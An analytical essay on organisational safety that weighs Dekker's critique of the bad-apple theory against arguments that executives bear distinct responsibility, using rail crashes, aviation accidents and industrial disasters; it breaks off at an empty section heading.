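# Whether blaming executives for disasters repeats the bad-apple error

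## The bad-apple theory and the move from operators to organisations

The bad-apple theory is the view that a system such as a railway, a hospital or an airline is basically safe and fails because of a few unreliable people, so removing them fixes it. Safety researchers have argued against it since the 1940s, mainly on behalf of pilots, nurses, train drivers and others who work closest to the danger. They disagree about what this means for executives, the senior officers with authority over budgets, pay, structure and priorities. Some think that blaming a chief executive for a disaster repeats the mistake at a higher level. Others reply that executives set the limits within which everyone else works, and so bear a responsibility that a train driver does not. The question comes up in every industry that runs hazardous technology, and now at the companies that build AI.

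Two crashes on Britain's railways raised the question of whether blaming executives repeats the bad-apple error. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train left Paddington station in London, passed a red signal and hit an express head-on at Ladbroke Grove, killing 31 people and injuring more than 400. Investigators at first blamed driver error, but that explanation soon lost credibility. A year later a rail broke under an express near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. This time attention turned to Gerald Corbett, chief executive of Railtrack, the privatised company that ran the track and signals. The Irish Times' *British Railtrack chief resigns* reports that the board refused Corbett's first offer to resign and accepted a second one a month after the crash. The board said the time was right for someone fresh, according to The Independent's *Railtrack chief quits* (2000). A commentator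 at The Independent reported political hints that Corbett had really been sacked.

In *A Broken Network*, a column published two days after the derailment, Monbiot (2000) had already objected that to blame Corbett "would be to exonerate the real offenders". He still thought Railtrack was at fault, because the rail regulator had told it two months earlier that its failure to cut the number of broken rails breached its licence. Corbett also blamed the system, telling MPs that privatisation had created "different safety cultures within different companies" and had set performance incentives against safety (Public Finance, *Corbett claims conflicts put rail safety at risk*, 2000). The official inquiry into Hatfield blamed the maintenance contractor and poor supervision by Railtrack. Kemp, an engineer who later reviewed the case in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, put much of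 the blame on the governance arrangements instead. It is therefore unclear whether the railway learned anything by changing its chief executive or only removed a more senior person.

### The theory and its remedies

The safety researcher Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, a handbook that first came out in 2002, breaks the bad-apple theory into three claims:

- Complex systems would work well if some unreliable people in them did not behave erratically.
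- Human error causes accidents, and is the main contributor to more than two-thirds of them.
- Failures are unpleasant surprises. They are foreign to the system and get into it only through people.

All three reappear in *Two Views of ‘Human Error’*, the opening chapter of a later edition. Dekker states the theory to attack it, and few people would endorse it in those words. He argues that people hold it anyway, based on what they do and say after something goes wrong. When two hard disks of classified data went missing from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and were found behind a photocopier, a senior US energy official said that the vast majority of staff did their jobs well but that the laboratory probably had "a few bad apples". Yet scientists across the laboratory routinely moved classified material without witnesses or log entries, because the official checks were so cumbersome.

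Under the bad-apple theory, people are the unreliable part, so the organisation has to protect the system from them. It suspends, demotes, retrains or prosecutes whoever erred, tightens procedures, and installs technology to monitor people or take over their work. Dekker calls the resulting progress an illusion, because the conditions that produced the error stay in place for the next person. His main case is a VIP jet that pitched up and down so violently during a descent that seven unbelted passengers died. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had ignored a warning light. But the light had been on for four months, and crews had no checklist for dealing with it. Slowing to less than 260 knots would have avoided the oscillations, but no manual included that instruction.

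Dekker also criticises new procedures. Each one closes the gap that the latest incident exposed, but as they accumulate, practice drifts further from the written rules. He points to the work-to-rule strike, in which staff bring a service to a halt by obeying every rule. Organisations keep using these remedies because they are cheap and allow a disaster to be presented as a local glitch. In *Human error*, a 2000 article in the British Medical Journal, the psychologist Reason adds that people find it more satisfying to blame individuals than institutions, and that managers have an interest in separating a worker's unsafe act from the institution.

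Dekker goes further in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, arguing that an organisation cannot both punish and learn, because people who fear punishment stop bringing bad news to the boss. His example is ValuJet flight 592, which crashed after take-off from Miami when oxygen generators in the cargo hold caught fire. All 110 people on board died. Prosecutors charged employees of a maintenance contractor who had loaded the generators without shipping caps, although there were none in Miami for them to fit.

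The example is good, but the rule Dekker draws from it is too strong, and Reason does not share it. Reason wants a "just culture", in which people agree on which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy. He cites a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless, which means roughly one in ten were not. So a person can reject the bad-apple theory and still think individuals are sometimes at fault.

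### From the sharp end to the blunt end

Researchers looking for causes beyond the person at the controls began with design. Dekker traces this work to Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones, who studied errors in Second World War cockpits and published their results in 1947. Pilots mixed up the flap and landing-gear handles because they looked and felt the same and were in the same place. An engineer could fix that, whoever was flying. Later researchers extended the same reasoning from the cockpit to the organisation around it.

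They began to distinguish between a "sharp end" and a "blunt end". The sharp end is the people in direct contact with the hazardous process, such as drivers and surgeons. The blunt end is the managers, boards, regulators and suppliers who provide those people with equipment, training and colleagues, and who also press them to run on time, spend little and keep customers content.

Ladbroke Grove shows how much the distinction can change an explanation. An investigator could stop at the fact that the driver passed signal 109 at red, but the signal shared a cluttered rack with many others and was notorious among drivers. Dekker writes that many drivers had passed it at red in the preceding years and that their union had complained that it was hard to see. The train also had no automatic brakes to stop it, because the industry had considered them too expensive. Network Rail (2007), the company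 that took over from Railtrack, later finished installing an automatic braking system that it said would have prevented the crash. The company put the risk of accidents from passed red signals at 93% below the 2001 level. The figure is the company's own, but it is plausible that the system reduced the risk, because automatic brakes guard against lapses by all drivers, which dismissing one driver cannot do.

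Dekker lists technology that monitors people among the bad-apple remedies, but automatic braking is exactly that kind of technology, and it seems to have worked. The type of remedy does not show whether the people who chose it believed in bad apples. The test is whether it changes the conditions the next driver will face.

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, gave the fullest account of how decisions at the blunt end turn into accidents. He distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, which lie dormant until they combine with a local trigger. He compared latent failures to pathogens that live in a body for years before stress or a toxin brings on the disease. In his account, senior executives set goals for production and safety and allocate money, equipment,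 people and time. Line managers turn those decisions into staffing, schedules, training and maintenance, and pass on any flaw in them. The flaw reaches the workplace as haste, ignorance or poor equipment, which make unsafe acts more likely. Very few unsafe acts do any damage, because an accident also needs a gap in every defence at the same moment.

Reason took his figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which had classified 387 root causes from 180 reports of significant events in 1983 and 1984. It attributed 52% to human performance and 33% to design. On Reason's reading, people were behind at least 92% of the causes, but operators started only about 8%. The claim that humans cause most accidents can therefore be true but misleading, because it does not separate operators from everybody else. The 8% is uncertain, though, because it appears to count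 only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems, and to leave out lack of knowledge or training, which made up 18%. Blaming operators for mistakes caused by lack of training or knowledge would roughly double their share. Dekker distrusts all such tallies, because what counts as an error depends on the standard the investigator picks.

Reason assumed that latent failures originate mainly in the errors of high-level decision makers, and that the higher a person's position, the greater their opportunity to create them. He also thought such errors were inevitable, even in the best-run organisations. Spending on production brings fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback, whereas spending on safety brings uncertain results, and the feedback may become compelling only after a major accident. Managers who must choose between them in the short term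 will therefore tend to choose production.

Ten years later, in the medical journal, Reason wrote of "latent conditions" instead of "latent failures", and said that the decisions behind them may be mistaken, "but they need not be". A latent condition is a weakness that results from an earlier decision, often one made by management, and goes unnoticed until it combines with other events. "Failure" suggests that somebody did something wrong, while a latent condition can result from a budget that was sensible when the board approved it. Reason thus traced many accidents to the top of the organisation without saying that the people there were at fault, so both sides of the argument about executives can quote him.

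### Local rationality and hindsight bias

Dekker tells investigators to assume local rationality, the idea that people's actions usually made sense given what they knew, wanted and faced at the time. People in dangerous jobs want to keep themselves and their passengers or patients alive. They also have to please customers, save money and finish on schedule, and employers choose them partly because they can balance those demands. In Dekker's view, an investigator who concludes that a crew was complacent has explained very little and should keep reconstructing the situation until the crew's actions look reasonable from the crew's point of view.

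Hindsight bias makes accidents harder to explain. It is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as more foreseeable than it was. Dekker describes an airliner that crashed short of a runway in India. Its automation was in "open descent mode", which controls airspeed by pitching the nose up or down and leaves engine power alone. The manufacturer commented that the crew should have known which mode they were in, but by then everybody knew that the mode had mattered. Dekker pictures the events before an accident as a winding tunnel, with the crew inside and the investigator outside, where its whole length is visible. From outside, an investigator can easily list what people could have done differently. Such a list may help to prevent the next accident, but it does not explain why people acted as they did in this one.

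Given this objection, the case against a person is weak if it rests on facts whose importance became clear only after the crash. It is much stronger if somebody gave a warning beforehand, as the drivers' union did about signal 109 and the rail regulator did about broken rails. Even then, it matters how many other warnings the same person had received. Local rationality explains an action without excusing it, because a decision can make sense to the person making it and still fall short of what the job requires.

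### Four things that "blame" runs together

People who ask who was to blame for a disaster may want to know who caused it, who was at fault, who has to answer for it or who is legally liable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew up a similar list, which he illustrated with the story of a drunken sea captain. According to *Hart on Responsibility*, he distinguished between the responsibility that goes with a role, causal responsibility, liability, and the mental capacity that makes someone a responsible person at all. Nobody in the dispute about executives doubts their capacity, but fault needs to be treated as a separate category.

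A person causes a harm if it would not have happened without something they contributed. The driver at Ladbroke Grove caused the crash in this sense, and so did whoever decided against automatic brakes. To be at fault, a person must also have had some control over events and have known, or been in a position to know, what might follow. Many other drivers had passed the same signal at red, which is a reason to doubt that this driver was much at fault.

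Having to answer for a harm is different again. According to Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, a person is responsible for something when someone else can call on them to answer for it, and they can accept that call while denying blame. A parent has to answer for a child's truancy because, before the child missed any school, it was already the parent's job to get them there. Duff calls the earlier duty prospective and the later answering retrospective. In safety, forward-looking responsibility is a duty that comes with a role, to see that someone keeps a risk under control and to answer for how they did it, whereas backward-looking blame holds a person at fault for a past harm.

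Legal liability can differ from all of these. An English court can convict a truant's parent even if the parent did everything a parent could. After the Ladbroke Grove crash, a court fined Thames Trains, which operated the commuter train, £2 million. In December 2005, 4NI reported, the Crown Prosecution Service announced that it had too little evidence to prosecute any individual. In 2007 Network Rail accepted a £4 million fine for the failings of Railtrack, which it had replaced five years before. The judge spoke of "incompetent management and inadequate process", according to the Birmingham Post, and the court heard that the failures flowed from "the culture at the top". The court therefore fined a company under new management for the failings of Railtrack's senior management, and no executive stood trial.

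The dispute about executives depends on which kind of responsibility one assigns to them. Dekker's warning against "shifting blame higher" is about fault and the belief that removing the person at fault repairs the system. People who say that leaders bear a distinct responsibility often mean the duty to answer for what happened. Corbett could have owed that duty as head of Railtrack whether or not a broken rail was his fault.

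## The argument that blaming executives repeats the error

Safety researchers argued against blaming pilots and train drivers for accidents, and critics of blaming executives apply the same argument to the people who run the company. Dekker makes a similar argument about supervisors in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, where he attacks HFACS, a scheme for classifying the human errors behind aviation accidents. Its designers, Shappell and Wiegmann, wanted investigators to look past the pilot to supervisors and the organisation. They noted that after a fatal crash a pilot's colleagues and supervisors often say they "knew it would happen to him some day". Dekker reads HFACS as then blaming the supervisors too, for failing to stop him. He calls this "shifting blame higher and further" and regards it as the bad-apple theory over again. On this view, investigators should ask why carrying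 on made sense to the supervisors, given what they knew and what else they had to achieve, just as they should with pilots.

In *Drifting into failure*, Dekker (2013) takes the argument above the level of supervisors. He writes that investigators who hunt for broken parts are using the same mechanical method even when they find the parts among managers or on the board. The preface to his *Field Guide* also lists "managerial deficiencies" among the labels that investigators use when they mean human error. None of these passages is about sacking or prosecuting a chief executive. GovLoop's *How organizations fail part two drifting into failure*, a blog summary of Dekker's book, connects the argument to blaming executives. It illustrates the hunt for a "bad actor" with Enron, the BP oil spill and the 2008 mortgage crisis, after which experts in the news blamed executives and brokers.

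Put together from these and related works, the objection has six steps:

- People judge an executive's decisions already knowing that a disaster followed.
- The decisions made sense at the time, given market pressure and what subordinates reported.
- Executives face boards, investors, regulators and competitors, so every blunt end is the sharp end of something larger.
- In a complex system, no single part contains the cause.
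- Removing an executive leaves the conditions in place for the successor.
- Fear of punishment stops bad news from travelling up.

Dekker's points about hindsight, complexity and fear are general, but he says specifically that managers' decisions are locally rational. His claim that removing people changes little is about front-line staff, so extending it to executives is an inference. The idea that every blunt end is a sharp end is also an inference, although much of his writing suggests it.

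### Knowing how it turned out

People who know that an outcome was bad tend to assume that the decisions behind it were bad too. Dekker objects that in complex work good processes sometimes lead to bad outcomes, and bad processes usually lead to good ones. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) applies this to organisations' decisions, using the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003 after foam debris fell off its external fuel tank. Under pressure from tight launch schedules and budget cuts, NASA had gradually come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue instead of a risk to the flight. Staff could clear maintenance issues through a simpler process, which got the shuttle ready sooner. At the time this was one decision among tens of thousands. The paper concludes that such everyday decisions "cannot be fairly singled out" afterwards to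 hold people to account, for example in a criminal court, because probably no one could have foreseen their link to the accident.

The same authors accept, however, that decision makers can assess the probabilities of outcomes, though not the certainties. This weakens their conclusion a good deal, because an executive who cuts track inspections can know that breaks will become more likely without foreseeing which rail will break. Any fault lies in taking that risk, and a consistent critic would find the same fault in an executive who made the same cut and had no accident. The word "everyday" also limits the argument to decisions that nobody had flagged beforehand, so it does not cover Railtrack's broken rails.

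Dekker's account of hindsight is also hard to apply to executives. He says people reacting to a failure focus on whoever was closest to it in time and space, and executives are usually far away in both. Dekker and colleagues cite Holden's analysis of investigated US aviation accidents between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96% of them in large part to the flight crew, and in 81% they reported people as the only cause. Hindsight may well distort judgments of executives who do come under scrutiny, but these investigations mostly focused on the flight crew.

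### Pressure from outside and reports from below

Dekker's main case in *Drifting into failure* is the financial crisis of 2008. In 2000 David Li published an equation, the Gaussian copula, that estimated how likely two pools of mortgages were to default together. It combined each pool's chance of default with a single constant for the correlation between them. Real correlations are not constant, and in a crisis they all rise towards one. But the equation gave traders a simple number, and soon banks, ratings agencies and regulators were using it. A bank that refused risked falling behind its competitors. Dekker argues that the idea looked bad only in hindsight, and that the outcome depended less on the equation than on the market that grew up around it.

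He also describes a "managerial feedback imbalance", much like the one Reason described in 1990, in which managers quickly see what a decision saved but not how much safety they gave up for it. Each uneventful month therefore looks like evidence that the saving did not reduce safety. Information about safety reaches them through committees and working groups, where people may ask for more data or play down the data they have. An executive can therefore act reasonably on a badly mistaken view of the risk. This is probably the most convincing part of the objection, because it explains how competent people who want no accidents can still make one more likely.

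The argument is less convincing as a defence of executives, because Dekker's own advice to managers would be pointless if they could not have acted differently. He tells them to feel uncomfortable when they are convinced that the business is going faster, better and cheaper. He also advises them to bring in people from other workplaces, who will notice what insiders have come to think of as normal, and to value a board member with the courage to say no when everybody else says yes. An executive who knows that feedback on safety is slow and weak has a reason to go looking for it.

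Market pressure works in much the same way. Dekker says an organisation usually cannot escape scarcity and competition without leaving the business. That is true, but companies in the same market can still choose different margins of safety. He also says the firms issuing mortgage securities earned a commission on each issue and bore no liability if the loans went bad, so they cared more about volume than quality. People inside and outside those firms had agreed to these terms. Whether people with the power to set such terms bear a special responsibility is a separate argument.

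### Where the search for causes should stop

Dekker supplies most of the material for the claim that every blunt end is the sharp end of something larger. Managers work under boards, regulators and shareholders, much as operators work under managers. Causes fan out "like cracks in a window", and a root cause is just where the investigator stopped looking. *The complexity of failure* gives the example of a Singapore Airlines jet that tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei. A critical taxiway light had burnt out. International rules on airport lighting did not bind Taiwan because it is outside the United Nations, for reasons that go back to the Chinese civil war.

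Dekker and Nyce (2011), in *Cognitive engineering and the moral theology and witchcraft of cause*, find the same pattern in the Chernobyl disaster. Valeri Legasov, the chief Soviet investigator, came to see the disaster as the culmination of many years of running the economy badly, and thought it "impossible to find a single culprit".

So stopping at the chief executive is a choice, but there can be good reasons for it. Somebody at Taipei airport could have replaced a light, but nobody there could settle the status of Taiwan. If everyone may blame the level above, nobody has to answer for anything. Dekker and Nyce admit that systems explanations leave open whom society can call on to take responsibility, and that this may have consequences that supporters of such explanations did not foresee.

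One such consequence is that a company can use a systems explanation to protect itself. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP published an analysis that traced the accident to a series of failed defences. Dekker and colleagues note that others saw this as an attempt to spread liability among the firms that worked on the well and the rig. They mention it to criticise the search for failed defences, but it also shows that attributing a disaster to many causes can be as convenient for a company as finding a scapegoat.

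Reason, who had done more than anyone to send investigators upstream, also came to worry about how far they were going. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese*, report five doubts about "remote factors" that he raised at two conferences in late 2003:

- Remote factors have little causal specificity, meaning that they do not point to one kind of accident in particular.
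- They are outside the control of the people managing the system, and mostly intractable.
- Many systems share their effects.
- The more exhaustive an inquiry is, the more likely it is to find them.
- They are present in normal times as well as before accidents, and only factors closer to the event distinguish the two.

Only some of these doubts apply to executives. A company controls its maintenance budget but not national economic policy, so the doubt about control is a reason for an investigator to trace causes as far as the executives but no further.

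The more damaging doubt is that a company may run with too few staff for years without an accident, so understaffing cannot by itself explain why a crash happened on a particular day. It might still explain why that company has more crashes than its competitors, but an inquiry into a single accident can hardly establish this, because doing so requires comparing many companies over many years. An investigator with only one accident to study should therefore be careful about saying that an executive's decision caused it, unless there is evidence of the steps connecting the two.

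### A return to the operator

Young and colleagues, four specialists in human factors and safety, think investigators already attribute too many errors to management. Reason's approach had become the standard template for investigations, and in their view overzealous use of it had produced an "illusion of management responsibility for all errors". They argue that investigators who insist on finding latent conditions will always find some, because every organisation has room for improvement.

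Young and colleagues' main case is a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a flooded runway at Bangkok on 23 September 1999. None of the 410 people on board reported a serious injury. The approach had gone badly, and just before touchdown the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to go around, which means to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later the captain decided to land after all and pulled back the thrust levers, without announcing his decision or taking control. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau described the event as an organisational accident and found deficiencies in the company's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues reply that the captain's action was irrational and contrary to his training, and that once one accepts this, "none of the latent failures are relevant".

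That does not follow. Pilots with better training for flooded runways might have planned the landing differently and never needed to consider going around. Young and colleagues also think the captain was under stress and almost certainly tired, and an airline has some influence over how tired its pilots are. Calling the action irrational means giving up on explaining it, which is what the principle of local rationality warns against. It also matters that one of the four, John Faulkner, was a retired manager of flight safety at Qantas, the airline that owned the aircraft. Young and colleagues concede that fixing the latent conditions undoubtedly made the airline safer.

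Their broader point about hindsight is better. Latent conditions are often present all along and look like causes only after an accident. They apply this to Reason's own analysis of an accident in which a BAC 1-11 lost a windscreen, which he traced to such things as low stocks of parts and badly labelled drawers. Many maintenance depots must have badly labelled drawers. A critic who blames an executive for "underinvestment" or "culture" is open to the same objection, since almost any company could have invested more.

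The critics who coined the phrase "illusion of management responsibility" do not claim that management is never to blame. They describe the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a classic organisational accident, with latent conditions going back nine years, that the crew could have done nothing to prevent. They think railways may fit Reason's model better than any other industry, and they count Hatfield among the crashes that poor maintenance caused and no driver could have prevented. This puts the origin of the Hatfield crash inside the organisation, though they do not say who in it was responsible.

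They are less careful about Ladbroke Grove, where they treat the driver's error as necessary and sufficient for the accident. It cannot have been sufficient, because many drivers had passed signal 109 at red without hitting anything.

Young and colleagues want investigators to pay more attention to the person at the controls, including panic and other emotions, which human-factors research had neglected. "Occasionally people really do just slip up", they write. Dekker would draw the opposite conclusion from the same doubts about blaming managers. He thinks investigators should look still further outwards because managers also work under pressure. The two sides even disagree about Chernobyl, which Young and colleagues present as the result of active errors by operators who kept disconnecting safety systems so that an experiment could continue.

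Dekker and Nyce describe the paper by Young and colleagues as part of a "regression" to earlier ways of thinking, and discuss it alongside criminal prosecutions and witch-hunts. This is unfair, because Young and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to reapportion blame, and whether the captain's action mattered more than his training is a question about causes. Their paper still does little to help anyone defend executives on Dekker's grounds, because it moves the explanation back towards the people he set out to protect.

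### No single part holds the cause

*The complexity of failure* contains the most theoretical version of the objection. It distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner is complicated because it has a huge number of parts, but engineers can take it apart and, in principle, describe it completely. It becomes part of a complex system when airlines fly it with tired crews, different training standards and procedures that have drifted from the written version. Each part of a complex system responds to local conditions, without information about the full effects of its actions. The system's behaviour emerges from the interactions between its parts, and a tiny change at the start can make a huge difference later.

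They borrow an example from Scott Snook, who studied how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook was at first puzzled that highly trained pilots could make such a mistake, angry with the controllers who had watched it happen, and disappointed in the task force that had failed to integrate its helicopters. Each time he looked closely, he ended up "sympathetic and unnerved", because he found nobody who had behaved abnormally.

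Cooper (2020) attacks Dekker's school of safety thinking in *The Emperor has no clothes*, and replies that most companies are complicated rather than complex. They have compartments and management systems, and analysis can usually connect causes to effects. An industry such as aviation may be complex, but the firms within it usually are not. Cooper also points to deep-sea fishing, where skippers decide alone whether to keep working in dangerous conditions, and where fatal accident rates halve when formal safety structures are in place. Nobody had introduced Dekker's ideas on the boats, so this does not test them. But if the figure is right, deciding to set up such a structure has a fairly predictable effect on the number of deaths, even though nobody can predict any particular death.

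The argument has a gap even if companies are fully complex. In the *Field Guide*, Dekker says an accident needs multiple factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". Suppose an executive's decision to cut maintenance was one of them. Then, by Dekker's definition, the accident would not have happened without it. He can fairly object to calling the executive the cause of the disaster, but he has not ruled out that the executive was a cause, or was at fault for that contribution. Ruling these out would take evidence about what the executive knew and could have done, which a general theory of complex systems cannot supply.

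Dekker and his co-authors might answer that any such account is one story among several, since the investigator always chooses which events to include. They do not think every story is equally good, but they say there is no procedure for deciding which one is correct. If so, the same doubt applies to a story in which everybody behaved normally. A court or board deciding whether an executive keeps the job still has to choose which account to accept.

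### Scapegoats and successors

Dekker and Nyce trace the strong desire for a culprit to Christian ideas about sin, especially Augustine's reading of the story of Adam and Eve, in which suffering comes from somebody's wrong choice. Augustine understood, they write, that people would rather feel guilty than helpless. An accident with no culprit is frightening because it suggests that nobody is in control, and people will readily find a scapegoat to relieve that fear. In the Swedish town of Rättvik, 70 people stood trial for witchcraft in 1671 after hundreds of children said they had flown to the devil's home at night.

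Their modern examples are prosecutions of front-line staff after accidents and near misses, and of doctors after medical errors. They do not discuss executives, but the idea would easily extend to them, because a board that dismisses its chief executive can reassure the public without changing anything else. In Dekker's view, an airline did this with a pilot, saving its public image by presenting him as erratic. The airline had let him, an experienced captain, fly a 747 with a co-pilot unqualified for the approach they had to make. In thick fog, with an old autopilot and a sick crew, the plane narrowly missed a building near an airport. A court convicted the captain of endangering his passengers, and he later killed himself.

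Dekker and Nyce offer a historical interpretation and do not measure what people feel or whom they blame. Even if the wish for a culprit has irrational origins, the person accused may still be at fault. The comparison with witches fails on this point, because the people accused in Rättvik had not flown anywhere with the children, while an executive may really have cut the maintenance budget.

The claim that removing someone leaves the conditions in place is also stronger for pilots than for executives. Dekker was thinking of people who inherit faulty equipment and have no authority to replace it. A new chief executive inherits the same market, regulator and debts as the old one, but can change budgets, staffing and targets. Only evidence on leadership changes, not the theory, can show whether new leaders do so in practice.

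An inquiry that Dekker admires suggests that investigators can examine management without looking for a villain. In 1989 an Air Ontario jet crashed at Dryden, Canada, after the pilot took off with ice and snow on the wings. Judge Moshansky, who led the inquiry, declined to name a probable cause and instead made 191 recommendations. Their subjects included how airlines introduce new types of aircraft, the effects of corporate takeovers, and how the airline selected its managers and how often it replaced them. The inquiry rejected the bad-apple theory but still treated the choice of managers as a safety issue.

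### Does blame stop people reporting problems?

Dekker calls it a "bizarre notion" that fear could be an investment in safety, and says that the balance of scientific opinion is "quite clear". He cites a 1997 book by Reason for the claim that fear keeps bad news from the boss, but gives no figures. Dekker and Nyce add that some practitioners have responded to prosecutions by refusing to cooperate with inquiries. They cite a 2009 newspaper article about airlines that demanded confidentiality deals before safety inspections, which sounds more like companies protecting themselves than like frightened employees. They also report that the number of medical errors brought to court as manslaughter in the United Kingdom had risen by up to 200% since the 1970s, but do not say whether doctors reported fewer errors as a result.

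Cooper makes the much broader complaint that no published, peer-reviewed study had shown that this school's ideas improve safety. Cooper cites two reviews of research on resilience engineering, the theory behind many of those ideas. One covered 472 publications and, according to Cooper, reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. The other covered 46 works and concluded that quantitative studies of resilience engineering's usefulness as a safety strategy were "entirely missing". Cooper works for the safety firm BSMS and defends behaviour-based safety, a rival approach that relies on observing how workers behave, and so has a stake in the dispute. Still, the criticism is fair when aimed at people who say that the science is settled.

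Cooper does not test Dekker's claim about fear, and so does not show that it is wrong. Cooper lists suppressed incident reporting among the industry's unethical practices, and says that such practices are more likely where companies put profit before safety and maintain a "culture of fear". Dekker and Cooper therefore agree that fear is associated with suppressed reporting, although neither measures the link.

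The effect of punishment on reporting would be difficult to measure, because an incident that nobody reports usually leaves no record. If reports fall after a prosecution, there may have been fewer incidents, or staff may have reported a smaller share of them. A convincing study would need an independent count of incidents, for example from flight recorders, to compare with staff reports. Even without one, it is reasonable to believe that harsh punishment discourages some reporting, since people have a motive to stay quiet, but this is a much weaker claim than Dekker's rule that an organisation cannot both punish and learn.

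It is also unclear what this implies for executives. Dekker's argument is about employees who have to tell a boss something unwelcome, and punishing the boss does not directly threaten those employees. The threat of punishment might lead executives to hide problems from the board and the regulator, or to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. But it might also make executives more eager to hear about problems early, while they can still fix them. The effect probably depends on the legal rule. Executives gain much more from staying ignorant if courts punish them only for what they knew than if courts also consider what they should have found out.

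## The argument that leaders bear a distinct responsibility

Some of the best reasons for excusing operators apply much less to executives. Dekker excuses operators partly because their employers make them formally responsible for an outcome without giving them full authority over the actions and decisions that lead to it. A train driver, for example, has to stop at red signals but has no say in where the signals stand or whether the train has automatic brakes. Dekker accepts accountability in general but objects to holding people accountable without showing that they were in control of the situation.

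His argument therefore depends on how much a person controlled, whatever their rank. The driver at Ladbroke Grove deserves leniency because other people had decided against automatic brakes, but that reason does not excuse the people who made the decision.

In *What about People's Own Responsibility?*, a chapter of the *Field Guide*, Dekker says the story that operators broke the rules is obvious but always incomplete, and contrasts it with a deeper story about the organisation around them. Executives belong in the deeper story because they run the organisation. An investigator who asks what executives decided, and why, is doing what Dekker recommends, but one who stops at the conclusion that the chief executive was greedy has given the same kind of incomplete explanation about someone more senior.

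### Authority and time to decide

Executives set many of the limits within which operators work. They decide how many inspectors the company employs, what a manager is paid for finishing early, who can overrule a safety engineer, and how much danger the company will tolerate before it stops work. They can also give operators more authority, for instance by letting a drilling crew halt a job without losing its bonus. Executives therefore help create the mismatch that excuses operators.

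Leaders also have more time to decide than pilots do. The captain at Bangkok changed his mind about the landing within about four seconds. A budget usually takes weeks, which is long enough to ask how far a cut will raise the risk, hear from the people who will have to manage with less, and change the figures. Surprise and momentary lapses of attention, which explain many pilots' errors, seldom explain budget decisions.

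Even chief executives have less authority than their responsibility requires. A board can refuse to spend more, and the head of a large company never sees most of what goes on in it. Because a chief executive formally answers for the work of thousands of people, the gap between responsibility and authority could be as wide at the top as at the bottom. The best reply is to hold executives responsible only for what they have some control over. Corbett could not have inspected every rail, but he had some control over how Railtrack supervised its contractors and what it did when the regulator complained. The argument from authority makes a chief executive responsible for decisions like these, but not for everything that employees do.

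Dekker comes close to accepting this argument in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013). The interviewer, Robert Wachter, asks what a hospital should do with staff who keep forgetting to wash their hands. Dekker would punish them only as a last resort, because punishment can become "an abdication of responsibility by those who run the system". A manager can install washbasins, remind everyone of the rules and then say the rest is up to the staff, even though the workload may leave them no time to wash or the soap may be hard to tell from the disinfectant.

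People can abdicate only a responsibility they have. Dekker evidently thinks that managers have a forward-looking responsibility, which their staff do not share, to provide conditions in which staff can do the job properly. He does not say that anyone should blame managers who neglect it, and he would presumably want to know why the neglect made sense to them. But he cannot consistently treat managers as just another group of people caught up in the system.

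### What leaders can change

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has written books on two of BP's disasters, goes further than Dekker. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he argues that a company's leaders can control what people do, though not what they think. He compares this to seat-belt laws. Drivers grumbled when belts became compulsory, then wore them out of habit and came to believe in them. He thinks campaigns to change front-line workers' attitudes wrongly try to change beliefs before behaviour, and at worst are a disguised way of blaming the workers.

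Hopkins begins from something close to local rationality. People learn from experience, and hardly anyone has experienced a major accident. A drilling crew may rely on one barrier in a well when the rules require two or three, because one has always been enough. Dekker would probably give the same explanation. Hopkins concludes that somebody above the crew has to impose a standard that does not depend on the crew's experience and check that people follow it.

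Hopkins also answers the point that managers get poor feedback about safety. Air traffic controllers hardly ever see a collision, but they record and study every case in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Drilling companies could do the same with well kicks, in which a crew temporarily loses control of a well. A month before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the crew took about half an hour to recognise a kick, which Hopkins considers far too long. An executive who counted kicks and timed the responses would not have to wait for a disaster to learn that something was wrong. Slow feedback is therefore a weaker excuse than Dekker suggests. Hopkins admits, however, that the earlier a warning sign comes in the chain of events, the looser its connection with an accident, and the harder it is to make people take it seriously.

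Organisational structure and pay matter for the same reason. In *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses that Contribute to Disaster*, Hopkins argues that mining companies need a senior executive with no production targets to make the case for the safety of mine-waste dams to the chief executive. Without one, he says, people lower down settle the conflict between production and safety, too often in favour of production. After a dam belonging to the mining company Vale failed at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019, an independent report found that the bonuses of staff overseeing dam safety depended almost entirely on financial targets. Even an engineer who tried to ignore the bonus had no power to change how it was calculated.

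Hopkins's examples also suggest that responsibility extends beyond the chief executive. He notes that the heads of large public companies often receive bonuses that depend on profit and pay out after about three years. Safety affects these bonuses only if an accident is bad enough to move the share price. Whoever approves such a bonus shares responsibility for what it encourages, and Hopkins thinks boards should make the final decision on risks that could destroy the company.

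He is more convincing about what leaders can control than about the results of their changes. He reports that BP gave its safety specialists much more power after the blowout, but gives no accident rates from before and after. Control also does not establish fault, since an executive may have had a good reason to leave a structure alone, though it does remove the excuse that nothing could be done.

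### How blame moves downwards

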